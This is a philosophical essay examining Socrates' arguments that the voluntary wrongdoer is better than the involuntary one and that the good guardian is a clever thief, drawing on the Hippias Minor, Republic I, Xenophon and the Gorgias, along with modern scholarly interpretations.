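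This removes the fallacy, but the conclusion is still strange. The bribed runner can be both a good runner and corrupt. It is harder to see how a man could be both excellent at justice and deliberately unjust, because his injustice seems to count against his being good at justice. So if the argument is valid, one of its premises is probably false. Hannan reports that most scholars who accept its validity take it as a *reductio*, an argument meant to discredit its premises by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from them, though she does not read it that way.

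Culverhouse, in a recent book reviewed in VoegelinView, also resists the charge of equivocation and argues that ability is somehow related to whether a man is good or bad. That is no doubt true, since nobody can act justly for long without some ability to tell what justice requires. But Socrates' argument requires the more able person to be the better one, and people who have that ability differ a great deal in how justly they behave.

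In *Being Good at Being Bad*, Agnes Callard defends Socrates without requiring justice to be a craft. She thinks he has found that in every activity that can go well or badly, people who flout a norm (break it on purpose) are better at the activity than people who flub it (break it by accident). This covers many activities that nobody would call crafts. For example, a comedian who mangles his grammar for effect speaks the language better than a beginner who can't help making the same mistakes.

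Manners are a harder case for her. Weiss was reminded of a mock etiquette book by the humorist Donald Ogden Stewart, which begins, "The perfect gentleman is he who never unintentionally causes pain". The joke depends on our expecting a gentleman not to cause pain on purpose either. A guest who insults his host by breaking every rule of the table must know the rules, but few people would call him better mannered than one who picks up the wrong fork. Friendship is harder still, because someone who betrays a friend's secret to hurt him does not seem better at friendship than someone who lets it slip.

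Callard's principle seems right for activities in which we judge people by their abilities, but it is doubtful for manners, friendship and justice, in which we mostly judge them by their conduct. She might answer that Socrates disagrees with the rest of us here, since on her reading he locates virtue in having a power rather than in using it. Perhaps he does, but then the examples can't persuade us, because almost all of them come from activities in which we already judge people by their abilities.

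### The man who limps on purpose

Aristotle calls the claim that the willingly bad man is better "a false result of induction", that is, a bad generalization from examples, and he attacks one of the examples. He says that a man who limps willingly is better than one who limps unwillingly only if "limping" means mimicking a limp. A man who was willingly lame would presumably be worse, and the same goes for moral character.

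In all of Socrates' examples, people who fail on purpose remain as good as they were. The runner can speed up, the singer can come back into tune, and the archer can hit the target with his next arrow. They are like an actor who limps across the stage and can walk home normally. A man who smashes his own knee to get out of the army is also lame by choice, but he can't stop being lame when he likes, and his legs are no better than those of someone born with a limp.

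Injustice may be harder to reverse. Someone who cheats his business partner may not be able to go back to being just the next morning, the way the actor goes back to walking. Socrates himself has reason to side with Aristotle, because in the *Crito*, in a passage that Stefou cites, he says that injustice damages the part of us it concerns, much as unhealthy living damages the body. If he means it, the deliberate wrongdoer harms his own soul and is like the man who smashes his knee. Aristotle allows elsewhere that voluntary error is preferable in a craft, so he and Socrates disagree only about character.

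Weiss is right that Aristotle jumbles the dialogue's two arguments. He writes as if the proof that the same man is true and false relied on the claim about voluntary wrongdoers, which Socrates does not make until later. She also thinks Aristotle's criticism is somewhat weaker once we see that the willing wrongdoer in the dialogue is simply the man who is able to do wrong. But her reading doesn't answer the case of the man who smashes his own knee. He is lame because he wanted to be, and he has lost the ability to walk properly.

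It also matters how far the argument depends on its examples. Richard Robinson thought that the two long arguments of the *Hippias Minor* were the only ones in Plato that rest mainly on a generalization from examples. Weiss answers that this is not strictly true, because before Socrates gets to justice he states the general principle that in all the arts and sciences the mind that errs voluntarily is better. If justice is an art or a science, the conclusion about justice follows from this principle, and the examples only help to make the principle plausible.

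On this view, Hippias conceded more by saying "Apparently" to the general principle than by any of his answers about feet and horses. Even so, he had not yet agreed that justice is an art or a science. Socrates then asks him whether justice is power, knowledge or both. Hippias could have said that it was something else, such as a wish to treat people fairly.

### The soul as a tool and as its user

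When a man steers badly on purpose, the purpose is his and not the rudder's. A man who limps on purpose also makes the choice himself, although Socrates talks as if his feet could limp voluntarily. Tools, feet and well-behaved horses are good because they do what their owner wants, and if he wants something bad, that is not a defect in them.

Socrates' question about slaves is much more loaded than his questions about the rudder and the horse, because slaves have wishes of their own. Hippias agrees that it is better to own a slave who goes wrong on purpose than one who does so by accident, but it is hard to see why. Weiss supposes that a slave's skill, in this passage, is carrying out his master's wishes. In that case a slave who does mischief on purpose fails at the one thing his master wants from him, though he may be a better cook than the slave who burns the dinner by accident. Stefou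 paraphrases the example as if the owner did the bad work by means of the slave's soul, which would make the slave an instrument like the rudder and the horse, but in the text the slaves themselves go wrong.

Weiss similarly observes that if Socrates had asked whether Hippias preferred a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on purpose or one who does so by mistake, Hippias might not have known what to say. Socrates instead asks which *mind* is better, which is easy to answer because the better mind is the one that can do whatever it wishes. But a patient wants to know which doctor is less likely to poison him, and that depends on what each doctor wishes to do as well as what each can do.

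Socrates finally asks about our own souls in the same way, as something we would like to have in the best condition. Mulhern, as Stefou reports him, thought that the argument treats the soul as one of a man's powers. On this reading, a man is good when he controls his powers, so it is better to do evil with one's soul under control than without. Stefou replies that a man whose soul is under control will always do good, unless illness or something similar prevents him. Socrates may believe this, but nothing in the examples supports it, since the runner has perfect control of his legs when he loses on purpose.

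It is also hard to see who the soul's controller could be. If I use my soul as a helmsman uses a rudder, then my wishes belong to me and not to it, and I may be a bad man with an excellent soul. Socrates rules this out in the ninth step by saying that the good man is the one with the good soul. Weiss notices that he draws no such connection between a soul and its owner for any other skill. If instead my soul does the wishing, the ninth step is reasonable. But then the soul's wishes help make it good or bad, so we can't draw conclusions about it from rudders and feet.

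Socrates could give up the examples of rudders and feet and still have the runner, the wrestler and the archer, who have wishes of their own. But Hippias specified that the runner who errs on purpose is better only at running, and the archer only at archery.

### Misspelling on purpose

In the *Memorabilia*, Xenophon, another of Socrates' younger followers, has Socrates put a shorter version of the argument to a young man named Euthydemus. They have been sorting actions into just and unjust ones. Euthydemus has agreed that it is wrong to deceive one's friends, but he soon has to allow exceptions. A general may encourage his frightened army by lying about reinforcements, and a father may get his sick son to take medicine by pretending that it is food. Socrates then asks whether it is more unjust to deceive friends to their harm intentionally or unintentionally. Euthydemus answers, as Hippias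 did, that doing it intentionally is worse.

Socrates asks whether there is a science of what is just, as there is of letters, and Euthydemus says there is. They agree that someone who makes mistakes in reading and writing on purpose is more literate than someone who makes them by accident, since he can read and write correctly whenever he chooses. The intentional deceiver knows what is just, and the unintentional one does not. So just as the person who knows letters is more literate than the one who doesn't, the person who knows what is just is more just. Euthydemus answers "Apparently," but adds that he isn't sure what he means.

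Weiss thinks it important that Xenophon's Socrates specifies harmful deception. Otherwise one might suppose that the deliberate deceiver is better because some deliberate lies, like the general's, do good. Xenophon's Socrates is also more open than Plato's about the assumption he needs, since he asks directly whether there is a science of justice. He does not go on to say that the good man is the one who does wrong on purpose. Euthydemus soon laments that all his studies have left him unable to answer a question about things he ought to know, and Socrates turns the conversation to self-knowledge. The argument seems meant mainly to shake a confident young man, whereas in the *Hippias Minor* Socrates says that he is as lost as Hippias.

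The historian George Grote thought Socrates and Plato really held that people who do wrong deliberately are better than those who do it by accident, and he found this doctrine startling. Xenophon also presents the argument, which gives Grote's reading some support, but one author may have borrowed it from the other, and neither shows Socrates simply asserting the conclusion.

Spelling is a well-chosen example because "literate" describes an ability. A man who can spell perfectly is literate even if he misspells every word on purpose. Socrates assumes that "just" also describes an ability, which Hippias could not believe. He also assumes that anyone who deceives on purpose knows what is just. To misspell a word on purpose, a man must at least think he is getting it wrong. But to lie to a friend about a horse's age, he only has to know the horse's age, and he may never have asked himself whether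 such lies are unjust.

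## The good guardian as the clever thief

Polemarchus concedes even more readily than Hippias that justice is a kind of expertise, which he takes to be the art of helping friends and harming enemies. Over the next page or so of the *Republic*, Socrates asks what this art is good for, and Polemarchus finds less and less to say.

### What the just man is useful for

A doctor is best able to help friends and harm enemies in matters of disease, and a ship's pilot is best able to do so at sea. Polemarchus thinks the just man is best able to do so in war, as an ally. But a doctor is no use to people who are well, nor a pilot to people on land, so Socrates asks whether the just man is likewise no use in peacetime. Polemarchus insists he is useful then too. Farming produces crops and cobbling produces shoes, so Polemarchus has to say what justice is useful for, and he suggests partnerships.

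Socrates argues that in most partnerships an expert is more useful than a just man. A draughts player is a better partner at draughts, and a builder is better for laying bricks. Polemarchus replies that the just man is the better partner in money matters. Yet anyone buying a horse would rather have a partner who knows horses, and anyone buying a ship would rather have a shipwright. The just man is the better partner only when someone wants to deposit money and keep it safe. Socrates extends the point to pruning hooks, shields and lyres, and concludes that justice is useful for things only while nobody is using them, so it can't be worth much.

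Polemarchus's last example was more respectable than Socrates makes it sound. Paul Shorey explains in his notes to Plato that banks were rare and that returning a deposit was the standard example of just conduct throughout antiquity. Polemarchus in effect falls back on his father's idea that justice is paying back what one has received.

Polemarchus also gave up the other partnerships too easily. Sean McAleer, in an introduction to the *Republic* hosted by LibreTexts, points out that Socrates makes him choose between a just partner and a skilled one. McAleer would like a draughts opponent who plays well and doesn't cheat. On this view justice is useful in every partnership, even though each partnership is about some other expertise. Socrates overlooks this because he is looking for a subject that belongs to justice alone, as shoes belong to cobbling.

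### The boxer, the doctor and the general

Socrates now turns from what the just man is useful for to what else he must be able to do:

1. Whoever is cleverest at striking a blow, in boxing or any other fight, is also cleverest at guarding against one.
2. Whoever is clever at guarding against a disease is also cleverest at giving it to someone unnoticed.
3. The man who is good at stealing the enemy's plans is also a good guardian of an army.
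4. So whoever is a clever guardian of something is also a clever thief of it.
5. So if the just man is clever at guarding money, he is clever at stealing it.

*Philosophy at the Gymnasium* counts this argument and the one about usefulness as separate replies to Polemarchus. Their methods differ, but the last step of this argument depends on the earlier result that the just man is the one to trust with deposits.

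The principle behind the argument, as Nawar (2021) states it in *Dynamic Modalities and Teleological Agency*, is that anyone skilful at an activity is proficient both at that activity and at its opposite. It is hard to say what counts as an opposite. In the *Hippias Minor* the opposites were telling the truth and saying something false, and later doing a thing well and doing it badly. In *Republic* I, one of each pair is always guarding, and Nawar doubts that this would work for many crafts, since it is unclear what a cobbler or a horse trainer would be guarding against. Also, nobody in these three cases is failing on purpose, since a boxer can box well both by blocking punches and by landing them.

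The boxer is the weakest case. Practice at throwing punches probably makes a boxer better at seeing them coming, but some heavy hitters can't defend themselves and some elusive fighters rarely hurt anyone. Nawar makes much the same objection. Socrates also argues here from skill in attack to skill in defence, but his conclusion that the good guardian is good at attack needs the reverse inference.

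The example of disease is much stronger, and it moves from protecting to harming, as the argument requires. Nawar suggests a way to support it that Plato never develops in much detail. Many ancient writers held that health depends on the right balance of hot and cold in the body. A competent doctor must then be able to warm a patient who is too cold and cool one who is too hot, and a doctor who can do both can also make a healthy person ill. The same is true of preventing disease, since someone who knows which well causes fever can keep its water from friends or serve it to enemies. A doctor is also well placed to cause harm unnoticed, because people expect the sick to get worse sometimes.

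The reverse does not hold. A man with a cough can infect a whole household without knowing anything about medicine.

The general is somewhere in between. Learning the enemy's plans helps in protecting a camp, and a commander used to planning surprise attacks will think of ways others might surprise him. But he also has to post sentries, dig ditches and keep his men awake. In the *Memorabilia*, Xenophon's Socrates lists being good at guarding and being a thief as two of the qualities a general needs, so he seems to think that a general might have one without the other.

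### Guarding and guarding against

Some of the argument's plausibility comes from the Greek. The verb *phylattein* means to guard something or keep it safe in the active voice, and to guard *against* something in the middle voice (a form for things one does for oneself). Polemarchus's just man guards money, but the boxer guards against a blow and the doctor against a disease. Shorey observes that this change of form helps Plato make the transition. The change also makes the opposite of guarding money look more obvious than it is. The opposite of guarding against a blow is presumably striking one, but the opposite of guarding money might be stealing it, losing it or leaving it unattended.

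The third case also involves a pun. *Kleptein*, "to steal", can also mean doing something by stealth, and Shorey keeps the pun in English by translating it as "stealing a march" on the enemy. A general who finds out where the enemy will attack has stolen their plans in this sense, though the enemy still have them. But Socrates' conclusion about the just man requires the word to mean theft.

The boxer protects his own head and hits somebody else's, and the general likewise guards his own army and steals from the enemy. Only the doctor can protect and harm the same person. In the fourth step, however, Socrates says that a man is a clever thief of the very thing he guards, which would worry somebody depositing money with him.

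Socrates also shifts from calling the general a "good" guardian to speaking of a "clever" one, and this change matters more than the pun. The Greek word is *deinos*, which can also mean "formidable". Someone who leaves his savings with a neighbour wants the neighbour to keep everyone else away from the money and to give it back. A clever guardian will do the first, but a good one must do both. Polemarchus presumably thought of the just man because he could be relied on to return the money. Neither returning it nor stealing it takes cleverness, since a guardian only has to hand it over or keep it.

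### From thief to guardian

McAleer illustrates the argument with computer security, where the person best at protecting a network is the person best at hacking into it, because he knows its weak points. McAleer's other example is Frank Abagnale, the forger in the film *Catch Me If You Can*, who ends up teaching FBI agents to spot forgeries. In both examples McAleer reasons from the thief's skill to the guardian's, which is the reverse of Socrates' inference.

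Skill at guarding is better evidence of skill at stealing than the reverse, because a thief needs to know only one way in, while a guardian must know them all. Suppose that a storehouse has ten weak points and that a man has a 90 percent chance of having noticed each one, independently of the others. He is practically certain to know at least one, which is enough to rob the place. But he has only about a 35 percent chance of knowing all ten (0.9<sup>10</sup>), so he would usually leave a gap unguarded. A retired burglar may be worth hiring as a guard, but his experience covers only the kinds of burglary he tried.

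The inference from guardian to thief is better than the reverse, since a guardian who knows every way in knows the one way a thief needs. But an old watchman may know how a thief would get over the wall and be unable to climb it. Guarding also doesn't require much knowledge of theft. People can protect their money by burying it or sleeping on top of it, and a dog can guard a house well without being able to burgle one.

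The argument therefore works best for a guardian who relies on knowing how thieves operate and who can also steal. Some guardians are like this, and Socrates needs the just man to be one of them.

### Autolycus

Having concluded that the just man is a kind of thief, Socrates suggests that Polemarchus must have got the idea from Homer. In the *Odyssey*, Homer speaks warmly of Odysseus's maternal grandfather Autolycus (an uncle in Shorey's translation), who was "gifted beyond all men in thievery and perjury". Socrates says that justice, according to Polemarchus, Homer and Simonides, is therefore an art of stealing, practised to benefit friends and harm enemies, and he asks Polemarchus whether that is what he meant.

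"No, by Zeus," says Polemarchus. He no longer knows what he did mean, but he still believes that justice benefits friends and harms enemies.

Shorey thinks the joke mocks the fashion for finding all modern wisdom in Homer. He also thinks Plato was amused by Homer's easy attitude to theft, and was showing that the rule of helping friends and harming enemies is on the same moral level. Autolycus is also a better choice than he first appears. Homer says that Hermes gave Autolycus his talent because his sacrifices pleased the god, so Autolycus was both thoroughly dishonest and on excellent terms with a god. Cephalus, who has just left to attend a sacrifice, had hoped to be on good terms with the gods by paying his debts.

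### What the argument refutes

Polemarchus keeps both his formula and the assumption that justice is a craft. McAleer shows that he can't do this and also deny that justice is a craft of stealing. Socrates blames the formula, but the conclusion also depends on the craft assumption, so Polemarchus could reject that instead. McAleer thinks he should, on the grounds that crafts, unlike virtues, are morally neutral.

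If Polemarchus gave the craft of justice a larger subject, he would answer the complaint that justice is nearly useless, but it would not help much against the conclusion that the just man is a kind of thief. His retreat to deposits mostly determines which crime the just man is good at. If justice were instead the craft of settling disputes, for example, the just man would be skilled at settling them unfairly, and Socrates could have called him a kind of crooked judge.

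Polemarchus refuses to accept that the just man is a kind of thief, even when Socrates adds that he steals to help his friends and harm his enemies. He seems to feel that a just man doesn't steal, whoever benefits. But his own formula, that justice is helping friends and harming enemies, allows a just man to guard his friends' money and steal his enemies'. I think this conflict is the most damaging result of the argument for him, and it doesn't depend on whether all good guardians make good thieves.

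Weiss (2025), in *Appreciating Republic 1*, reads the passage similarly, holding that the comic episodes in Book I, including the thief, all have a serious point. Polemarchus's just man hands out benefits and harms without regard to moral rules, so if stealing helps friends and harms enemies, he has no reason not to steal. She also defends the comparison with crafts, because someone who distributes good and bad things has to distribute them correctly, which takes expertise. Terence Irwin, by contrast, thought that Plato gave crafts so much room in Book I to expose the weakness of Socrates' views on justice.

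Weiss can defend the comparison because she distinguishes two kinds of justice. According to the BMCR review *Justice in Plato's Republic* (2026), one is the everyday virtue of acting justly, and the other is the art of making other people just. Only the second is a craft. This distinction avoids calling ordinary honest people thieves, but it fits the passage imperfectly, because the opposite of making people just is making them unjust, not stealing their money. Socrates later asks whether the just can make people unjust by means of justice, but here he is still talking about deposits.

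Shorey calls the fallacy intentional. The joke about Autolycus supports him, and so perhaps does Polemarchus's cautious reply to the last step, "The argument certainly points that way." Shorey thinks this reply shows a sense that something is wrong, although he admits that such replies are often just a mannerism. But a deliberate fallacy can contain premises that its author believes. Weiss (2022), in *Cephalus, Polemarchus, and Socrates on Justice*, traces the idea that one skill can produce good or bad things to the *Hippias Minor* and also to the *Crito*, where Socrates is serious.

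### Where Plato seems to mean it

When Socrates tells Crito that he wishes the majority could do the greatest evils, since they could then do the greatest goods, he infers the guardian's ability from the thief's. This is less safe than the reverse inference, since a drunk with a torch can burn down a house he could never build. But Socrates has a different kind of harm in mind. He says that the majority can make a man neither wise nor foolish, although they are about to put Socrates himself to death. Perhaps making someone foolish on purpose requires an understanding of minds that could also be used to make him wise.

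People can also do harm without any such understanding, as Socrates says in Book VI of the *Republic*. He attributes the corruption of talented young men mainly to the public, which shouts its praise and blame in assemblies, law courts and theatres. This crowd does enormous harm, but he does not think it can educate anyone.

Socrates explains why so few people with a gift for philosophy turn out well. The more vigorous a seed or an animal is, he says, the more it suffers from the wrong food or climate. In the same way, the most gifted souls become exceptionally bad if they are badly brought up. Great crimes come from strong natures ruined by their upbringing, and a weak nature never does anything great, good or bad. Even natural courage and moderation can help to lead a gifted person astray.

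This is close to the thought behind the clever thief, but the gifted young man is not much like Hippias, who can spell a name rightly or wrongly as he pleases. The young man's gifts could have made him a philosopher or a criminal, and his upbringing largely determines which he becomes. Once he is a criminal, he can't become a philosopher at will.

In Book VII, Socrates makes a similar claim about intelligence. After telling the story of prisoners in a cave who take shadows for reality, he says that education turns the whole soul to face the right way, rather than putting sight into blind eyes. Other so-called virtues of the soul come from habit and practice, but the power of thought never loses its strength, and it becomes useful or harmful depending on where it is turned. His example is the clever rogue, who has a small soul but sees very sharply whatever he is after. The sharper his sight,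 the more harm he does. If someone had cut him loose in childhood from the pleasures that drag his attention downwards, he would have seen the truth just as sharply.

The passage supports the idea that the same intelligence can serve good or bad ends. But the rogue Socrates describes has never looked toward the good, so the passage doesn't show that a person could see the good clearly and still choose to be a thief.

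Plato also returns to the guardian who might turn thief. The guardians are the rulers and soldiers of the city Socrates describes in the *Republic*. In Book II he compares them to well-bred dogs, gentle to the people they know and fierce to strangers. In Book III he worries that they may turn on the citizens, like sheepdogs that behave like wolves. They have to be strong enough to fight off enemies, which makes them strong enough to rob their own city. To prevent this without weakening them, Socrates relies on their education and forbids them to own gold, silver or any private property beyond what they need.

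## Whether a just person could use justice to do wrong

Socrates concludes that the person who does unjust things voluntarily is the good man, but he adds "if there be such a man". In other dialogues he holds that no one does wrong willingly. If he believes that here too, he thinks his conclusion applies to no one.

The wording doesn't settle whether he believes it. The Greek for "if" in this clause is *eiper*, an emphatic form. Hannan thinks it may express doubt, but Greek writers also used it for things they took to be true. Hoerber, whom Stefou cites, read the clause as a warning not to take the dialogue's puzzles seriously.

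### Why the two claims are consistent

Hannan points out that Socrates can hold both that willing wrongdoers are better than unwilling ones and that there are no willing wrongdoers, though the two claims seem to conflict. A notice saying that trespassers will pay a fine doesn't become false if nobody trespasses. In the same way, if nobody does wrong willingly, no real case can count against the claim that willing wrongdoers are good.

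This makes the claim safe but threatens to make it empty. If there are no willing wrongdoers, then in the logician's sense of "all", it is true both that all of them are good and that all of them are bad. Socrates presumably means something more. In Fowler's translation he says that such a man *would be* no other than the good man, and a claim about what would be so can be true or false without any actual cases. Anyone who jumped over the Parthenon would be a good jumper and not a bad one, though nobody will ever do it. Likewise, Socrates thinks that doing injustice on purpose would take power and knowledge, and he has argued that these make a soul good.

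Taken together, the two claims even have a reassuring consequence:

1. If a good soul does injustice, it does so voluntarily.
2. No one does injustice voluntarily.
3. So a good soul never does injustice.

Hippias agreed to the first premise in the argument whose conclusion he couldn't accept. Once Socrates adds the second premise, the first helps to prove that good people do no wrong. But in the *Hippias Minor* Socrates only hints at the second premise and doesn't argue for it.

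### Being able to do wrong and wanting to

For Socrates, a person has power if he can do what he wishes when he wishes. Someone can therefore have the power to do injustice and never use it in his life, because he never wishes to. A pharmacist, for example, knows which medicines in her shop would kill her son. This doesn't make her a worse mother, and it helps her keep those medicines out of his reach.

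Ravi Sharma thinks Socrates can escape his puzzle along these lines. According to the review of his edition, *Plato's Hippias Minor*, Sharma's Socrates accepts that a moral expert would also be skilled at immoral actions. But the expert never wants to do wrong, and so never does.

A pharmacist who knows how to poison her son doesn't do it because she loves him, and that love is not part of her expertise. A colleague with the same training and a grudge against the boy could use it to poison him. If the moral expert's good desires are likewise separate from his expertise, someone else could have the same expertise and bad desires, so expertise alone would not make anyone just. If the good desires come with the expertise, moral expertise is unlike pharmacy, and Socrates needs to explain the difference.

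### What Socrates makes of his conclusion

Many scholars think Plato meant the intolerable conclusion as a reason to stop treating justice as a craft. Stefou quotes Robin Waterfield, who says the comparison fails because a craftsman can't guarantee, simply as a craftsman, that anyone will use his product well, while virtue by definition "must be used well". A. E. Taylor had already said that knowledge of the good is the only knowledge nobody can misuse. Blundell's reason is that justice has internal goals, as every craft does, but they are the goals of morality itself, so nobody can use justice for immoral goals outside it.

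Blundell's reason doesn't quite separate justice from the crafts. A doctor who poisons a patient for money is using his medical knowledge, even though he is not pursuing health, the internal goal of medicine. Similarly, a judge who sells his verdicts may know exactly which verdict would be just. Blundell could reply that the judge knows about justice but doesn't have it. That seems right, but it implies that justice is more than that knowledge.

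Hannan objects to this whole approach because Socrates suggests that justice is power, knowledge or both, and Hippias merely agrees. She thinks Plato would have given the suggestion to Hippias if he had wanted to discredit it. This is not a strong objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his usual method, Socrates gets people to agree to premises that turn out to be inconsistent with what they first said, and he usually proposes those premises himself.

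In *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies* (2006), Roslyn Weiss argues that Socrates is fighting Hippias and doesn't have to believe what he himself says. She presents Socrates as defending justice against immoralists, people who pursue wealth, pleasure and power with little regard for anyone else. *Eristic Socrates* (2020), a review of the book, names Hippias as one of her examples. The text gives her some support. Hippias agreed without hesitation that being the wisest and most powerful at arithmetic made him the best at it, and he prides himself on being able to do almost everything. Someone who judges people by their abilities will find it hard to explain why the good man isn't the one best able to do wrong.

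But Hippias is an odd immoralist, since he is the one who protests that people who do wrong on purpose can't be better. Kang, in another review titled *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies* after Weiss's book, finds her harsh portrait of him a bit strained. Kang's main complaint is that Weiss's Socrates manipulates and cheats his opponents to win, and that a just person who resorts to unjust means has already lost to the enemies of justice. The complaint has less force here than elsewhere, because Weiss thinks the arguments of the *Hippias Minor* are valid. The ending is a harder problem for her, because Socrates says there that he can't agree with himself either. If he only wanted to defeat Hippias, he had no need to include himself, though he may be speaking ironically.

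Weiss also has an unusual view of the thesis that no one does wrong willingly. In a 2007 BMCR review of Weiss's *The Socratic Paradox and Its Enemies*, Singpurwalla explains that Weiss takes the thesis to mean only that injustice fails to bring people the good life they want. On this view, a man may knowingly choose injustice without doing it "willingly". If that is all the thesis means, the clause about there being no such man gives Socrates little help. The runner in his example counts as voluntarily slow simply because he is slow on purpose, and on Weiss's reading plenty of people are unjust on purpose.

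According to Hannan, Rusty Jones and Ravi Sharma argued in 2017 that Socrates accepts his conclusion. They add a premise from other dialogues, that nobody can promote his own interests by acting unjustly. An expert in justice would know this, and so would act only justly. This proposal has the advantage of leaving Socrates' account of skill unchanged. The expert is still able to act unjustly, just as a man is able to burn down his own house but doesn't because he would be the one to suffer.

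On this account, whether a person misuses justice depends on what he thinks is in his interest. In *Republic* II, Plato's brother Glaucon presents the case that no one is willingly just, because everyone would prefer to be unjust if they could get away with it. Someone who agreed with this but could always tell just actions from unjust ones would misuse his skill whenever it was safe. Jones and Sharma can exclude him only if they hold that expertise in justice includes knowing that injustice harms the unjust person. Hannan finds it troubling that Plato gives no sign in the *Hippias Minor* that he is thinking about interests.

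Stefou argues that knowledge of what is good for the soul determines what a man wishes, and that his wishes activate his abilities. The just man knows how to do wrong and is theoretically capable of it, but doesn't because he doesn't wish to. Stefou says the same about the good runner, whose knowledge of what is good in a race leads him to choose only that. But athletes sometimes lose on purpose, and Socrates' argument depends on their being able to. Stefou also says that knowledge deactivates the power to do shameful things. This claim seems unnecessary, because by Socrates' definition a man who never wishes to do wrong can still have the power to do it, provided that he would succeed if he wished to.

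Hannan thinks Socrates hasn't made up his mind. In his last speech he says he goes "astray, up and down" about these matters, and the Greek word, which she translates as "wavering", is the last word of the dialogue. He describes himself in quite this way only once elsewhere, in the *Hippias Major*. She thinks he is drawn both to his own argument and to Hippias's belief that we should be more lenient towards people who do wrong involuntarily. Both can be true if no one ever does injustice voluntarily. So in her view Socrates sees this thesis as a possible solution to the puzzle, which gives him a reason to adopt it, but he didn't already hold it when the conversation began.

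Sharma now takes the wavering less seriously than he and Jones did in 2017. According to the review of his edition, he thinks it shows only that Socrates is sometimes uncertain because his use of "voluntary" conflicts with the ordinary one. This is hard to reconcile with Socrates' earlier remark that the opposite of his present opinion sometimes seems true to him. Hannan's reading fits that remark better.

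It is less clear that Hannan's solution preserves what Hippias believes, since it implies that nobody does injustice on purpose, at least in the relevant sense. Hannan replies with the example of two diners who leave a restaurant without paying, one thinking that she has paid and the other knowing that she hasn't. In her view, both act from ignorance, but the first is ignorant only of a fact about her bill, while the second is ignorant of what justice requires. Hannan argues that the second kind of ignorance is more serious, so we can punish it more severely. This keeps Hippias's penalties but changes the reason for them. Hippias would surely say that the second diner knew perfectly well that she ought to pay.

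### Evidence from the trial and the prison

If Hannan is right, Socrates should sometimes talk as if voluntary wrongdoing were possible, and she finds two places where he does. One is at his trial, where he says that if he corrupts the young, he does so involuntarily, and that the law does not bring people to court for involuntary wrongs. This implies that the law is for people who do wrong voluntarily. Hannan thinks that if Socrates believed there were no such people, he would have put it differently. He could have said that nobody corrupts the young voluntarily.

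The Stanford Encyclopedia, by contrast, takes the thesis to lie behind these lines. Socrates' argument just before them gives that reading some support. He says that bad people harm those around them, and that he would not be so stupid as to make his own companions worse and suffer for it. The same kind of reasoning leads him elsewhere to say that no one does wrong willingly. He is also defending himself before a jury under an existing law, and a defendant who privately thinks that no one could ever break a law may still choose to argue only that he hasn't broken it.

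Brickhouse and Smith, whose view Hannan discusses, try to reconcile the passages by arguing that an action is involuntary insofar as it harms the person who does it, but may be voluntary insofar as it harms somebody else. On their view, Socrates can approve of punishing some people and still say that no one willingly harms himself. Hannan doubts that the *Apology* is concerned with this distinction, and thinks that only people who assume Socrates already held the thesis need it.

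Her second passage comes from the *Crito*, where Socrates asks whether one must never do wrong voluntarily. She compares this to telling people never to bench-press a Boeing 737, since there is no point in forbidding what no one can do. This evidence is better, because Socrates is talking privately to an old friend and has no jury to win over. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because if people do wrong out of ignorance, telling them never to do it may help to cure the ignorance. Socrates then says that injustice is always bad for the person who commits it, which is the main premise he would need for the thesis.

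Both passages show that Plato was willing to let Socrates talk about voluntary wrongdoing in the ordinary way. They don't show that Socrates had yet to adopt the thesis, since people can use ordinary language without accepting what it implies, as astronomers do when they talk about sunrise. Even if Hannan is right about when Socrates adopted the thesis, Hannan still has to explain why knowledge of justice, unlike knowledge of sums, should prevent people from using it badly.

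### Learning justice and learning carpentry

In the *Gorgias*, Plato contrasts a skill that people can misuse with one that they supposedly can't. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept treatment when his brother could not. He thinks an orator could beat a doctor in a public contest for a doctor's post. But he warns that people should use rhetoric as they should use any fighting skill. If a trained boxer beats his parents, the city should not banish his trainer, who meant him to use the skill against enemies and wrongdoers. The pupil is to blame, and so is a pupil who misuses rhetoric.

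Up to this point rhetoric is like arithmetic in the *Hippias Minor*. It can serve good or bad purposes, and nothing in it favours the good ones. Socrates then asks what happens if a pupil arrives without knowing what is just and unjust. Gorgias says that he will teach him that as well, and Socrates argues as follows:

1. Someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter, and someone who has learned medicine is a doctor.
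2. So someone who has learned what is just is a just person.
3. A just person does just things and never wishes to do injustice.
4. So an orator who has learned what is just will never wish to use rhetoric unjustly.

Gorgias can no longer say what should happen to a pupil who misuses his teaching. His follower Polus complains that Gorgias claimed to teach justice only because he was ashamed to admit that he didn't.

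The argument depends on the meaning of "just". Someone who has learned carpentry is a carpenter because he can make a sound table, and he is still a carpenter if he makes a wobbly one on purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who has learned what is just can recognize and do just things, but the third step needs him to *want* to do them. When Xenophon's Socrates compares justice with spelling, he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the deliberate deceiver is the more just. Spelling and carpentry are too similar to explain the difference. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates has added a claim that doesn't come from the crafts, that a just person never wishes to do wrong.

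A little later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates gives a reason why nobody should do wrong. He tells Polus that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in their cities, even if they can kill or banish whomever they like. People wish only for what is good. A tyrant who kills an innocent man because he expects to benefit, but harms himself instead, does what seems best to him but not what he wishes. Hannan infers that real power, in this passage, requires knowing what it would be best to do.

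This stricter sense of "wish" would block the argument of the *Hippias Minor*. If having power means doing what one wishes, and nobody wishes for injustice, then there is no power to do injustice. Socrates could not then say that the better soul has more power to do disgraceful things as well as fine ones. But he doesn't use the strict sense there. Stefou notices that Socrates allows even the man who knows nothing about sums to "wish" to tell falsehoods.

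### Knowledge that temptation cannot overcome

In the *Protagoras* Socrates denies that a person can know what is best and be too weak to do it, and Hannan takes his argument as a step towards a kind of knowledge that nobody could misuse. Most people say that pleasure, fear, anger or love often overcomes what they know. Socrates gets them to admit that they call a pleasure bad only when it leads to greater pain or deprives them of greater pleasures, so that by their own standard the pleasant is the good. Someone who knowingly does a bad thing because pleasure overcomes him would then be doing it because *good* overcomes him, which is absurd. He must have taken a smaller good for a larger one. Pleasures close at hand look larger than they are, and people could avoid such mistakes with an art of measurement.

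Weiss thinks that Socrates doesn't believe the claim that no one acts against what they know, and is only ridiculing Protagoras's claim to teach virtue. A review in Bryn Mawr Classical Review gives a good reason to doubt her, which is that Xenophon and Aristotle both report that Socrates held this view.

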